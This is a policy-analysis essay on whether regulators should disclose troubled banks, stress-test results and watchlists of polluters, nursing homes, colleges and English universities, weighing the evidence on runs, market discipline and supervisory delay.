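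### What happens to banks on the problem list

Secrecy looks better in the records of FDIC-insured banks. In *Troubled Banks*, Oshinsky and Olin (2006) studied 1,996 banks, excluding thrifts, that were on the FDIC's problem list between 1990 and 2002. Each time an examination produced a rating of 4 or 5, they recorded what had happened to the bank by its next examination, merger or failure, provided that came six to 24 months later. A bank that stayed on the list could appear several times, so the study had 3,747 observations.

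| What happened next | Observations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners upgraded the bank to 3 or better | 1,326 | 35% |
| The bank merged with another | 228 | 6% |
| The bank stayed on the list | 2,077 | 55% |
| The bank failed | 116 | 3% |

These outcomes are measured after one step, so a bank rated 5 in 1991, 4 in 1992 and 3 in 1993 would count once as staying on the list and once as recovering. Oshinsky and Olin report that most banks that stayed on the list eventually recovered. Since a bank can fail only once, the 116 failures represent about 6 percent of the banks in the study.

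The true failure rate was probably higher, because the study leaves out anything that happened less than six months after an examination. In the later period that Correia and colleagues studied, examiners returned to banks close to failure about every six months, so many failures would come too soon after the final examination to be counted. Conditions were also improving for most of the study's period. Of the banks listed in 1990, 23 percent had recovered by the next step, compared with 53 percent of those listed in 1997. In the harder years from 1980 to 1995, about a third of the problem banks that received formal orders from the FDIC failed.

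Banks that recovered were stronger when they received the bad rating. Their tangible capital averaged 6.7 percent of assets, compared with 3.9 percent at the banks that failed. Running costs took up 88 percent of income at the banks that recovered and 116 percent at those that failed, so the failed banks were losing money even before counting their bad loans.

Capital helps explain why these banks benefited so much more from extra time than the thrifts of the 1980s did. A typical listed bank still had capital, so its owners would lose money if a gamble failed, and a few profitable years could repair the damage. The 415 thrifts that were insolvent in 1982 had no capital left.

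Supervisors also seem to have restrained troubled banks better than the Bank Board restrained thrifts. Gilbert, in *Implications of Annual Examinations for the Bank Insurance Fund*, studied banks that failed between 1985 and 1990. Among 473 banks that examiners had downgraded to 4 or 5 at least a year before failure, annual asset growth was about 20 percentage points lower in the year after the downgrade than in the year before. Banks that had been paying dividends cut them, on average by the equivalent of $146,000 a year for a bank with $50 million of assets.

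Failing banks tend to shrink anyway, so the downgrade did not cause the whole change. Gilbert compared banks that were equally close to failure and found that those rated 4 or 5 still grew more slowly than those rated 1 or 2. This suggests that a supervisor can stop a weak bank from growing rapidly without telling the public it is weak. The finding doesn't rule out gambling, because a bank can move its money into riskier loans without growing.

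### What stricter supervision does

If secrecy hides delay, the most important question may be how much a supervisor's patience helps or harms. Supervisors are strictest with the weakest banks, so simply comparing banks under strict and lenient supervision would not answer that question. Correia and colleagues found a way around this problem for the 2008 financial crisis.

Many healthy state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examiners. Federal examiners tend to grade the same bank lower. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, some of these banks happened to be due for a federal examination and others for a state one. The two groups had looked alike before the crisis, so later differences should reflect how strict their examiners were. The study covers about 3,600 banks, all with less than $10 billion in assets.

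| Outcome | Effect of stricter supervision | Average for all banks in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing by the end of 2013 | +3.2 percentage points | 3.4% |
| Time from Lehman's failure to the bank's closure | −432 days | 962 days |
| Insurer's loss on a failed bank, as a share of its assets | −9.2 percentage points | 22% |
| Growth in lending, mid-2008 to the end of 2013 | −5.8 percentage points | 14% |
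| Chance of a public enforcement action | +5.7 percentage points | 18% |

Strict examiners made banks admit more losses and pay smaller dividends, and more of the banks they examined failed. The effect on failures was about twice as large in areas where house prices had fallen most. The loss of lending was temporary, since the two groups had lent about the same amount by the end of 2018.

Under strict supervision, the insurer would lose about $9 million less on a failed bank with $100 million of assets. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 116 failed banks. Correia and colleagues calculate that faster closure can explain at most about a third of the saving. Smaller dividends probably account for some of the rest. Strict supervisors may also have closed healthier banks, which cost less to close.

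The insurer may still have paid more in total under strict supervision, even though it lost less on each failed bank. Suppose that of 100 equal-sized banks, two fail under lenient supervision and cost the insurer 27 percent of their assets, while five fail under strict supervision and cost it 18 percent. The insurer loses the equivalent of 54 percent of one bank's assets in the first case and 90 percent in the second. Some of the banks that lenient supervisors left open may have failed after 2013, which would narrow the gap in total losses, but others may have recovered.

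The experiment therefore partly supports both sides. Banks with lenient supervisors were more likely to survive the crisis, as defenders of secrecy would hope, but those that failed had stayed open longer and cost more.

### What would show the effect of publication

None of this evidence compares troubled banks whose names were published with those whose names were kept secret. Every bank in Oshinsky and Olin's study had a confidential rating, so the study shows that banks can recover under secrecy but not whether secrecy caused the recovery. If the ratings had been published, investors might have pressed the banks to raise capital and recover faster, or more of the banks might have failed in runs. In the savings-and-loan crisis, secrecy coincided with misleading accounts, weak supervision and an insurer that had run out of money. Regulators could have ended the secrecy and still left the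 insolvent thrifts open.

Correia and colleagues studied the effects of examiners' strictness, not of publishing ratings. Strictness led to more public enforcement actions, so some of the effects might come from publicity, but the study cannot separate these from the other effects of strictness. Publishing ratings could also make supervisors stricter, as publishing orders after 1989 seems to have made them act faster. In that case, publication might indirectly cause some of the results in the table, including the extra failures and the temporary loss of lending.

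A proper test would start with banks that had the same confidential rating and the same treatment from supervisors. The regulator would choose at random which names to publish, then follow both groups for several years and compare how many banks recovered, merged or failed, how much capital they raised, and what the failures cost. Comparing banks rated 4 with banks rated 3 would not work, because a rating of 4 brings restrictions as well as a place on the list.

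Even this test would miss some effects. If bankers and examiners knew that any bad rating might become public, they could behave differently at every bank, including those whose names stayed secret. To measure that, the regulator would have to publish all the ratings in some regions and none in others, and compare all the banks in those regions, including those that were never on the list.

Either test would need many banks. Suppose 8 percent of listed banks fail under secrecy and publication would raise this to 12 percent. Even if the regulator assigned individual banks at random to secrecy or publication, it would need almost 900 in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The FDIC's list had 39 banks in September 2026. Even at the end of 1987 it had about 1,575, fewer than the two groups together would need.

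## Publishing totals, delayed ratings or stress-test results instead of names

No regulator has run such an experiment, but several have released part of what they know about weak banks. From 1990 until February 2025, the FDIC published the combined assets of the banks on its problem list. The Federal Reserve published stress-test results in 2009 and has done so every year since 2012. These results estimate how much capital individual large banks would lose in a hypothetical downturn. Critics of secrecy have also proposed publishing ratings after a delay.

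### What the combined assets revealed

Readers could learn almost nothing about small banks from the FDIC's total. In early 2020 the listed banks held $49 billion of assets, so adding a bank with $900 million would have raised the total by less than 2 percent. The other listed banks' assets could change by that much in an ordinary quarter.

A large bank was much easier to identify from the totals. Writing for Brookings, Klein pointed out that each of the ten largest banks had more than $300 billion of assets, and that only one bank in the country had between $80 billion and $90 billion. Below about $50 billion, enough banks were similar in size that outsiders probably could not tell which one had joined the list.

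Thomas inferred from the jump in late 2021 that a very large bank had joined the list. These are the figures behind that inference:

| End of | Banks on the list | Combined assets |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 46 | $50.6 billion |
| December 2021 | 44 | $170.2 billion |
| December 2022 | 39 | $47.5 billion |

The average bank on the list had about $1.1 billion of assets in September 2021, so it would have taken more than 100 banks of that size to add $120 billion to the total. Two banks with $60 billion each could also have added that much, as could one large bank. However, the total had fallen by a similar amount by the end of 2022, and the simplest explanation is that a single bank left the list.

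Outsiders therefore knew the bank's rough size but not its name. They could look for clues in public accounts and enforcement orders, but could easily pick the wrong bank. A wrongly suspected bank could point to its accounts but could not legally disclose its rating. Klein expected banks of about that size to feel pressure to emphasize their strength, which would make the listed bank easier to identify.

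The FDIC also takes almost two months to publish its quarterly figures, so a downgrade on October 1 would not affect the published total until late February.

### Why the FDIC stopped

Travis Hill, then the FDIC's acting chairman, announced the end of the series in February 2025, along with the results for the previous quarter. According to American Banker's *Banking finishes 2024 strong but less so for small banks*, Hill described this as a return to the original practice of publishing only the number of banks. The FDIC's *Fourth Quarter 2024* shows that the number had just fallen from 68 to 66.

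Hill worried mainly that a jump in the total could start a run, either on the bank that had joined the list or on one that people wrongly suspected. Global Relay's *Bank Biz* reports that the growth of the largest banks had made such jumps "comparatively easier" to trace. Hill also thought that supervisors might avoid downgrading a large bank in poor condition for fear of the reaction. Finally, examiners regularly downgrade large banks for reasons other than their finances, and customers might mistake such a downgrade for a sign of insolvency.

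In *FDIC Ends Disclosing Total Assets of Banks on “Problem Bank List”*, Richter (2025) objected that the FDIC had published the total for more than 30 years without the harm Hill described. Richter also noted that Silicon Valley Bank's depositors ran because of losses in the bank's own accounts, and that fear of exposure is supposed to keep bankers from taking foolish risks.

The 2021 jump supports Richter's view on runs. The total stayed far above its usual level for most of 2022, and no American bank failed that year. But this was one episode in a calm period, when few depositors paid attention to the FDIC's statistics. The same jump in March 2023 might have frightened customers of every bank whose size roughly matched the increase.

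Outsiders can't check Hill's claim about reluctant supervisors, because they don't know which large banks deserved a downgrade but did not get one. Klein shared Hill's concern but drew the opposite conclusion, that regulators should publish every bank's rating. Hill's point about downgrades for nonfinancial reasons will matter less if the agencies adopt the new CAMELS scale, which ties a rating of 4 more closely to financial performance.

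Without the total assets of the banks on the list, the public knows less about how much the insurance fund could lose. The 39 banks on the list in September 2026 might have $10 billion of assets or $300 billion. But the total could also be badly misleading, as it was just before the failures of 2023.

Private ratings partly substitute for the unpublished names. BauerFinancial's *All New Bank Star-Ratings Now Available* claims that its list of problem banks comes "pretty close" to the FDIC's. BauerFinancial sells bank ratings, and nobody outside the agencies can compare the names on the two lists.

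Bruce Cahan, a Stanford lecturer, estimated banks' ratings from public accounts and described his method in a letter to regulators. Cahan (2020) gave half the weight to loans that had stopped paying interest and left out the last component of CAMELS, sensitivity to market risk. On a scale from 1 (best) to 4, Silicon Valley Bank scored 1.11 at the end of 2018, slightly better than JPMorgan Chase at 1.20. Silicon Valley Bank had not yet bought most of the bonds that later ruined it, so the score may have been fair at the time. But such a formula would have been unlikely to detect the danger later, because the bonds were not bad loans.

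### Publishing ratings late

Klein proposes that regulators publish every bank's composite rating but keep the component grades and examination reports secret. Klein accepts that some delay may be sensible if it is not too long, and cares more about a firm commitment to publish than about the exact number of months. Regulators could start with old ratings, such as those from 1998 to 2008. Cahan proposed a delay of two quarters and the publication of each bank's full rating history.

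#### What a delay saves

Delaying publication gives managers time to repair the bank before customers hear about its problems, and could make them more willing to admit those problems to examiners. In the earlier example based on Prescott's argument, hiding losses cost the bank $6 million on average, while reporting them cost $3 million plus the cost of the public reaction. If a delay cut the cost of that reaction from $10 million to less than $3 million, reporting losses would again cost the bank less than hiding them.

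The delay would therefore have to remove more than 70 percent of the reaction. A reaction that weak would also give the bank much less reason to avoid a bad grade, so a delay long enough to protect honest reporting may leave little market discipline.

#### What a delay loses

Cole and Gunther estimate that once a rating is about six months old, a bank's latest accounts are a better guide to its survival. A six-month delay would therefore release ratings at about the time they became less useful than the accounts. The problem is worse for banks close to failure, because examiners return to them about every six months and might have replaced a rating before the public saw it.

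Suppose examiners rate a bank 4 in March and lower the rating to 5 in late August, and the authorities close the bank in October. With a six-month delay, depositors would learn about the 4 in September but not about the 5 until the following February, four months after the closure.

A delayed list would also name banks that were no longer in trouble, since about a third of the bad ratings in Oshinsky and Olin's study were followed next by a rating of 3 or better. The agencies could publish upgrades at the same time, but people would then notice which banks had not received one.

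Delay matters far less if the purpose is to hold supervisors to account. Ratings from 2008 would be very unlikely to start a run today, but researchers could use them to check how consistently examiners graded banks. Even a ten-year delay would allow such research, although it would not help depositors.

### Publishing findings instead of grades

In *If Only We Knew the Problems Facing America's Banks* (Advisor Perspectives, 2024), William Dudley, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, called for disclosure of urgent supervisory warnings about problems that are costly to fix or threaten a bank's profits or survival. He would also disclose the agreements that stop a badly run banking company from making acquisitions. Investors sometimes see a merger collapse without learning that such an agreement was the cause. He considered changes in ratings less useful, because outsiders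 cannot always connect them to a particular problem.

The number of warnings gives some idea of how much the public does not see. In June 2023, 18 large banks had a total of 221 supervisory findings outstanding, up from 157 a year earlier. Silicon Valley Bank had accumulated more than 30 before it failed.

Dudley suggested waiting about six months before disclosure so that managers could fix the simpler faults and start on the harder ones. Future of Capitalism's *Dudley Pushes Transparency in Bank Regulation* (2024) doubts that this would strike the right balance and says it might only postpone the trouble.

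Supervisors knew of problems at Silicon Valley Bank by December 2021 and warned its managers repeatedly during 2022, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024). With the six-month delay in Dudley's plan, the public might have learned of the earliest concerns in about June 2022, three months before the date by which Guynn considers the bank effectively insolvent. Investors might have pressed it to raise capital while it still could. Alternatively, depositors, almost all of them uninsured, might have run nine months sooner, when the bank's losses were probably smaller. Warnings issued after early September 2022 would have stayed secret until after the bank failed.

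This approach works best for banks with shareholders who can sell. Someone must also decide which findings are important enough to publish. After 1989, companies used similar discretion to avoid disclosing some enforcement orders. There may be fewer warnings to disclose now that the OCC and FDIC have narrowed "matters requiring attention."

### Publishing at once, but only in normal times

Mehran and Spatt oppose delayed disclosure. In their September 2024 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they ask supervisors to disclose downgrades and some other, unspecified aspects of examination ratings in "real time." They had argued in their earlier post that late disclosure does more harm than early disclosure because it leaves the bank less time to recover and may lead people to conclude that supervisors have let problems build up at other banks too.

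They limit the proposal to normal times and leave open what, if anything, regulators should publish in a crisis. That limit would be hard to apply, because somebody would have to decide when normal times had ended, and depositors would probably take any halt in publication as a warning. The limit also conflicts with Bouvard and colleagues' advice to disclose more about individual banks in a crisis.

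Mehran and Spatt cite several leaks as evidence that disclosure does not cause runs. One, in 2024, revealed that 11 of 22 large banks had only a "fair" grade for operational risk and governance. Another, in October 2023, concerned supervisors' questions to seven regional banks. Neither led to a run. But a weak grade for operations is much less alarming than a composite rating of 4, and customers cannot tell from a count of 11 banks whether theirs is one of them.

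Mehran and Spatt also discuss a bank that was named, Deutsche Bank, and connect the disclosure of its problems to its sale of $11.5 billion of new shares in the summer of 2014. In July of that year, the press reported that US regulators had criticized the bank the previous December, and its shares fell by 3 percent. The bank had announced the sale in May, so the press report cannot have prompted it, although two senior employees credited a whistleblower's earlier attempt to alert investors with prompting the sale. The case shows that shareholders of a very large bank can react mildly to such news, but it is weaker evidence of how a small bank's depositors would react.

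### The 2009 stress test

In early 2009, many investors feared that the largest American banks were insolvent. Supervisors estimated how much each of 19 banking companies, all with more than $100 billion of assets, would lose by the end of 2010 if the recession deepened. They then calculated whether each company would have enough capital left, and on May 7 they published the results by name. Nine companies needed no more capital. The other ten were short by these amounts:

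| Company | Shortfall ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Bank of America | 33.9 |
| Wells Fargo | 13.7 |
| GMAC | 11.5 |
| Citigroup | 5.5 |
| Regions | 2.5 |
| SunTrust | 2.2 |
| KeyCorp | 1.8 |
| Morgan Stanley | 1.8 |
| Fifth Third | 1.1 |
| PNC | 0.6 |
| **Total** | **74.6** |

The companies had a month to produce a plan and six months to carry it out. The Treasury had promised to provide any money that investors would not. Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley sold new shares within a day or so of the announcement. By the November deadline, only GMAC, which specialized in car loans, still needed government money to fill its gap.

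Nobody ran on the ten companies, even though the government had just announced that they needed capital. Anyone who read about Bank of America's $33.9 billion shortfall also knew how and by when it would be filled. Depositors would have no such assurance about banks on the problem list. Most of these banks are too small to sell shares to the public at short notice, and no agency has promised to supply capital that they cannot raise.

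Prescott and Slivinski accept publication of the stress test results but not of CAMELS ratings. They argue that the stress test was meant to restore confidence, which supervisors could do only by publishing what they found. A routine examination is meant to protect the insurer, and it depends more on what the bank is willing to reveal.

It is hard to say how much disclosure helped. The government had already put capital into most of these companies and guaranteed much of their new debt, and bank shares had been rising since March. If supervisors had published the same shortfalls without a promise of money, the result might have been very different.

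#### What investors learned

Morgan, Peristiani and Savino (2014), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test*, examined how the 19 companies' shares moved around the main announcements. Investors had already largely worked out which companies would need capital, but not how much. Companies whose shortfalls were larger than expected had worse abnormal returns.

For example, if investors expected a company to be $3 billion short and the test showed $5 billion, the news was the extra $2 billion. Investors would have learned little from the ten names alone, because they had already guessed most of them. At least for large, closely watched companies, an amount seems more informative than a place on a list.

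The Federal Reserve has repeated the tests, and Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017) studied several rounds in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*. They pointed out that the usual event study averages share-price movements, so if good results raise one bank's shares by 2 percent and bad results lower another's by 2 percent, the average is zero, even though investors learned something about both. They therefore measured the size of each movement and ignored its direction.

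By that measure, share prices moved more than usual when the Federal Reserve published results, and investors traded more. The effects appeared to be larger for riskier companies and those with more debt. Flannery and colleagues found no evidence that investors and analysts did less research of their own as a result, one of the dangers Goldstein and Sapra had described. But both studies cover some of the most heavily analyzed companies in the world, so they can't show how investors or depositors would use similar figures for a local bank.

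### The European tests of 2010 and 2011

European authorities published their first bank-by-bank stress-test results in July 2010. Seven of the 91 banks failed the test, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of losses at its banks.

The new European Banking Authority ran another stress test in 2011 and found eight of 90 banks short of capital by a total of €2.5 billion. Dexia, a Belgian-French bank, passed comfortably in July and needed a government rescue in October.

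Investors at the time worried that Greece and other countries might not repay their debts, and European banks held many of those countries' bonds. Neither test assumed that a European government would default. In 2010, the authorities counted losses only on government bonds that banks held for trading, which excluded most of the government bonds they owned. Europe also had no common fund to recapitalize banks. A weak bank had to rely on its own government, which might be in trouble too, so the authorities had reason to fear what a harsher test would reveal.

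The 2011 test was still useful to investors because the authority released about 3,000 figures for each bank, including its holdings of each country's government bonds. Investors who thought the official scenario too mild could assume a Greek default and calculate the losses themselves, while an ordinary depositor would mostly have seen that Dexia had passed. Detailed data can therefore be valuable even when the official verdict is wrong, at least to professionals who know how to use them.

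### American stress tests in 2026

The Federal Reserve still publishes each bank's stress-test results every year. In June 2026, it tested 32 banks against a severe recession in which unemployment reached 10 percent and commercial property prices fell by 39 percent. The Federal Reserve (2026) projected combined losses of more than $708 billion, but every bank stayed above its minimum capital requirement. The results did not change any bank's capital requirement. Current requirements will stay in place until 2027, when the Federal Reserve plans to use models revised after public comment.

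The stress test covers less than 1 percent of the country's banks, and its scenario may leave out the danger that matters. Interest rates fall in the 2026 scenario, which raises the value of bonds. Silicon Valley Bank failed after rates rose, and another rise would add to banks' already large unrealized losses on securities.

Hintze (2026) traces the current changes in stress-test rules to a 2024 lawsuit alleging that the Federal Reserve's secret models produced volatile and sometimes unjust results. The Federal Reserve (2025) proposed to publish its models and scenarios every year and invite comments before using new scenarios or making important changes to the models. To allow time for comments, it also proposed to test banks' balance sheets as of September 30 rather than December 31.

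The Federal Reserve (2026) announced the final version of the changes on September 30, 2026. Its board had approved them by six votes to one, according to Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). From 2028, the Federal Reserve will average each bank's two latest results when setting the bank's capital requirement. If a bank's capital ratio fell by 2 percentage points in one test and 4 in the next, the requirement would reflect a fall of 3. The Federal Reserve expects its changes to roughly halve the yearly swings in requirements.

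TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade* reports that Michael Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, argued that the changes would seriously weaken the test and leave the financial system relying on results that lacked credibility. Publishing the models lets outsiders find mistakes in them, but it also lets banks prepare for the test. Suppose a published model predicts losses of 8 percent on one type of loan and 4 percent on another that is equally risky. A bank could switch to the second type and report a better result without becoming safer.

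Supervisors have not published CAMELS ratings in the same way. Bloomberg Law's *US Regulators Propose Reshaping Secret Bank Ratings Process* (2026) described the proposed new scale as a change in how examiners "secretly rate banks." As of December 2026, the Federal Reserve publishes its estimate of how a deep recession would affect JPMorgan Chase, but a business with $2 million in a local bank cannot find out whether examiners expect that bank to fail.

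## Watchlists published by regulators outside banking

Three other American agencies kept watchlists secret and then released them under pressure from journalists or politicians. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) named polluting plants in 2011, the Education Department named colleges in 2015, and the agency that oversees nursing homes named hundreds of them in 2019. None of these institutions has to repay its customers on demand, so publication could not start a bank run. That makes it easier to see whether publicity makes a badly run institution improve. England's universities regulator still refuses to name the institutions it thinks may close, and naming them could cause harm more like a bank run.

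### Polluting plants

The EPA compiled its Clean Air Act watch list every month for its own staff. The agency listed a plant if it appeared to be a serious or repeat violator and officials had taken no formal action against it for many months, according to the Center for Public Integrity (2011), an investigative news organization. The list therefore recorded slow enforcement as well as pollution, including slow enforcement by the states, which do most of the work of enforcing federal environmental law.

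Richard Alonso, a former EPA enforcement official who by then represented companies, told the Center that the agency feared the public would see the list as a "most-wanted list." State officials disliked it because it could make them look slow. The Center cautioned that some listed plants might not be serious or chronic offenders.

The Center and NPR obtained the July and September 2011 versions through a freedom of information request and published names that November. The Center reported that within days the EPA had posted the September and October lists on its website and begun to publish similar lists for water pollution and hazardous waste.

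Plants were leaving the list quickly even before it became public. The first version that the Center published had 464 facilities. The September version had 383, of which 47 had joined since July, according to KPBS (2011), which carried NPR's report. If the longer list was the one from July, 128 plants left in about two months. Attributing every departure after November 2011 to publicity would therefore overstate its effect, since many would have happened anyway.

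Evans (2016), in *The Clean Air Act Watch List*, dealt with this problem by estimating the effect of being listed separately from the effect of being publicly named. This was possible because some plants were listed while the list was secret, and the EPA later made only some versions public. Listing reduced the average probability of a violation by 10 to 15 percentage points, and public release reduced it by 15 to 23 points.

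Evans found that publicity mattered at least as much as the regulator's private attention. None of the studies of American problem banks separates these two effects as directly.

It is less clear who put pressure on the plants. People who live beside a refinery cannot avoid the air it pollutes, and few electricity customers know which plant supplies them. Local newspapers, lawyers, shareholders and state regulators may all have played a part. *The Clean Air Act Watch List and federal oversight of state enforcement* (Evans and Stafford, 2019) examines whether the list gave the EPA, which rarely uses its formal powers to discipline lax states, an informal way to influence them. A state official embarrassed by the list could easily respond by starting formal enforcement. Bank regulators seem to have reacted similarly after 1989, when they issued more orders and issued them sooner.

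The names came out in a national series of news stories, so a list that an agency posts quietly every month might have less effect. A lower probability of violation does not measure how much less pollution the plants released, since some violations concern permits rather than emissions. The EPA has since abandoned the list.

### Nursing homes

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the main US public health insurance programs and oversees the nursing homes they pay for. Its Special Focus Facility program gives extra scrutiny to homes with a long record of poor care. In 2019 the program had room for only 88 homes, according to the Center for Medicare Advocacy, a legal group that represents patients. CMS published their names. About 400 other homes, or 2.5 percent of all certified homes, were candidates because of their poor records but had no place in the program. Only CMS,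 the homes themselves and their states knew which homes were candidates.

Senators Bob Casey and Pat Toomey asked CMS about the program in March 2019. CMS gave them the April list of candidates, which they published in a report in June. The report named 395 homes, according to Consumer Voice, an advocacy group for residents. Later that week, CMS agreed to release the list every month, as the senators announced in the Senate Aging Committee's *Casey, Toomey Secure CMS Commitment to Publicly Release Monthly List*.

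CMS disputed the claim that families had lacked this information. AAPC's *CMS releases list of special focus facilities candidates* quotes an agency official who pointed out that almost 3,000 of the country's 15,000 nursing homes already had a public health inspection rating of one star, the lowest. But even if all 400 candidates were among them, families could not distinguish those homes from the other 2,600. The public ratings could also mislead families, because a candidate's overall rating might be two stars rather than one, according to the Center for Medicare Advocacy's account of the senators' report.

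Some families could act on a published list of troubled care homes. A person choosing a home for a parent can avoid a listed one if another nearby has a free bed. Moving someone who already lives in a listed home is harder, particularly if the resident is frail or has dementia.

The release also showed how long homes had been candidates for the program. TribLive, a Pennsylvania news outlet, reported that homes could remain candidates for as long as 62 months. The Grove at Latrobe, a 107-bed home, had been one for 31 months. CMS took no special action against candidates, so a home could spend years on the list without the attention the program was supposed to provide. Publication let outsiders see this delay, and supporters of naming troubled banks hope it would expose regulatory forbearance in the same way.

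It is harder to tell whether the homes improved. Pennsylvania had 16 candidates on the April list and 20 on the next one, but those numbers are a poor measure of care because CMS helps states pick candidates from among their worst performers. If it always picks about 400, the list will stay the same length even if every home in the country gets better.

A better test would compare homes just bad enough to be candidates with homes just good enough to avoid candidacy, before and after June 2019. This would isolate the effect of publicity better than any test on banks, because a bank rated 4 faces restrictions whether or not the public knows its rating, while candidacy had almost no consequences for a nursing home other than the publicity that began in 2019. If the two groups diverged after publication, publicity would be the most likely reason. However, the COVID-19 pandemic reached American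 nursing homes about nine months later and disrupted both occupancy and inspections, so only the first few months after publication would give a clear answer.

### Colleges

American colleges depend heavily on federal grants and loans to their students. When the Education Department has concerns about a college, it can stop sending this money in advance, a restriction called "heightened cash monitoring." Under the stricter of two levels, the college has to pay the students first and then ask the department to reimburse it.

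*Inside Higher Ed*, a trade publication, asked for the names of these colleges in the summer of 2014. The department refused and did not respond to an appeal that November, according to AACRAO's *Dept names more than 550 colleges* (2015). The publication reported this in March 2015. A day later, the department told the colleges that it would release their names because their status was "a matter of public interest," *Inside Higher Ed* reported. The department published most of the list on March 31. Of the 556 colleges under monitoring at the start of that month, 487 were on the lower level and 69 on the stricter one.

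The Department of Education at first withheld the names of about 20 colleges that had "severe findings" from audits, according to PBS's *Dept. of Ed names 20 schools facing financial investigation* (2015). It released them on April 3, a few days after the other names, although they were likely the ones that mattered most to students.

The list mixed very different problems. *Analyzing the Heightened Cash Monitoring Data Release* (Kelchen, 2015) describes academic, financial and administrative concerns. The law firm Husch Blackwell warned in *Murky Heightened Cash Monitoring Revelations* (2015) that some listed colleges were neither close to collapse nor guilty of serious misconduct. Ted Mitchell, the under secretary of education, called being on the list a "caution light", not necessarily a red flag. An applicant who saw only a college's name on the list could easily have confused the two.

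Applicants could choose another college, but enrolled students might lose credits if they transferred. Investors in the largest for-profit chains learned little from the watchlist, because publicly traded companies already had to disclose that they were under monitoring.

One of those chains, Corinthian Colleges, shows why a list of weak colleges is hard to evaluate. In June 2014, Corinthian, which was already short of cash, announced that the department had placed it under monitoring and was delaying payments to it by 21 days because it had missed reporting deadlines. BuzzFeed News' *Education Department Names 556 Colleges Under "Heightened Cash Monitoring"* reported in 2015 that the delay pushed the company toward bankruptcy and that it was selling its schools.

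When the regulator delays federal aid by three weeks, a weak college can fail before any student has reacted to the news, because its bills are still due on time. Suppose a college receives $365 million of federal aid a year, or $1 million a day. If every payment arrives 21 days late, the college has to find $21 million from somewhere else.

The number of listed colleges that later closed would be a poor measure of the effect of publicity, because many were already weak and monitoring made them short of cash. A researcher could instead compare listed colleges whose status had been secret with those in chains that had already disclosed it. If naming a college drives away applicants, enrollment after March 2015 should have fallen more at the colleges whose status had been secret. The comparison would still be rough, because the chains that had disclosed were for-profit companies and many of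 the other listed colleges were not.

### Whether to name English universities at risk of closing

The Office for Students regulates higher education in England and directly monitors the finances of about 285 institutions. Its *OfS financial viability and sustainability risk assessment framework* (2026), published in July, sorts them into five categories. Category 3 means "actual financial concerns," category 4 means "acute financial concerns," and category 5 is for institutions leaving higher education. The regulator publishes totals but does not ordinarily name institutions, and it does not expect universities to reveal their category.

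In November 2025, Susan Lapworth, then the regulator's chief executive, told MPs the regulator was concerned that 24 institutions might close or otherwise leave the market within 12 months, including seven with more than 3,000 students (House of Commons Education Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). It had the same concern about roughly 26 more over two to three years. By December 2026, 15 institutions were in category 4 and 58 in category 3, according to LBC's *Universities face £1.4bn cash crisis as income from international student recruitment falls*.

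The older groups appear to match the new categories. If they do, the group in most danger shrank by nine institutions, while the next group more than doubled. As with the FDIC's count, outsiders cannot tell from the totals how many institutions recovered.

The two categories now cover about a quarter of the institutions that the regulator monitors, whereas about 1 percent of American banks were on the problem list in September 2026. Lapworth described the assessments as deliberately conservative, so most of the named universities would probably stay open.

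#### The case for naming them

In 2010, seven universities were placed on an "at high risk" register. New Statesman (2011) reported that the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, argued in 2011 that students should learn more about such institutions.

Students can lose a great deal if they are not warned. At the same hearing in 2025, the MP Caroline Voaden described international students who had given up jobs and homes to study at Schumacher College, a very small institution in Devon, and learned on arrival that their course would not run. A public warning might have kept them from coming.

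The harm can also begin well before a closure. Wonkhe's *What does OfS think students are for?* (December 2026) described interviews with students who had lived through closures. Classes had often been canceled, staff had left and quality had fallen long before any announcement. Disabled, mature and international students were among those hit hardest.

Wonkhe's *Why are all the risks that students face being kept a secret* objects that students and applicants, who may borrow heavily to attend university, lack access to information that others may receive. The regulator may share details about universities in categories 3 and 4 with government departments and the national research funder. It also accepts that lenders may expect a university in category 4 to tell them about formal action. However, the regulator's rules allow it to publish plans for a possible closure when students need them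 to make informed choices, and it may require a university in category 4 to warn its current and future students.

#### The case for secrecy

The Office for Students argues that its categories change often, are meant for its own use and should not guide anyone else's decisions. Janet Daby (2025), an education minister, told Parliament that the names of institutions at material risk were "highly commercially sensitive."

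The main danger is that applicants would avoid a named university and so make its position worse. Suppose a university has 3,000 students on three-year courses, each paying £10,000 a year. It breaks even and has £5 million in cash. When it loses a student, it saves only £2,500, because its buildings, staff and debts cost almost the same as before. If publication cuts each new intake from 1,000 to 800, the figures would be:

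| Year after naming | Missing students | Shortfall that year | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | £1.5 million | £3.5 million |
| 2 | 400 | £3.0 million | £0.5 million |
| 3 | 600 | £4.5 million | −£4.0 million |

The university would run out of money early in the third year, although it was breaking even when the regulator named it. It would have about two years to cut costs, merge or win back applicants, compared with about two days for Silicon Valley Bank. But cutting costs would mean fewer courses or less support for the remaining students.

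Lenders can act much faster than students. Matthew Howling, a lawyer at Mills & Reeve, warns in *What do the OfS' new risk categories really tell us* that a category 4 rating could lead a lender to demand early repayment just as the regulator paused its own funding, which could make a university insolvent. Two years of cash would not help the university in the example if it owed £15 million that the bank could demand at once.

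Loan contracts can require a university to tell its lenders when it is in trouble, so the creditors who could bring it down fastest may already know. This weakens the case for secrecy somewhat, because keeping names from the public then mainly prevents the slower loss of applicants. Publication could still worsen the university's position with lenders, by alerting those whose contracts do not require disclosure or by making a patient lender nervous about the next intake.

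#### What would happen to the students

A warning is more useful if students know how they would finish their degrees, but the MPs found serious gaps in this area. Ministers told them that an insolvent university could keep operating while its students completed their courses or transferred, but legal specialists said that liquidation would require it to stop trading immediately. In May 2026, the committee called for an early-warning protocol that would begin when the regulator judged a university at risk of insolvency, according to Times Higher Education's *No plan to stop 'disorderly exit' if university goes bust, say MPs*. The protocol would give the government time to prepare without naming the university publicly.

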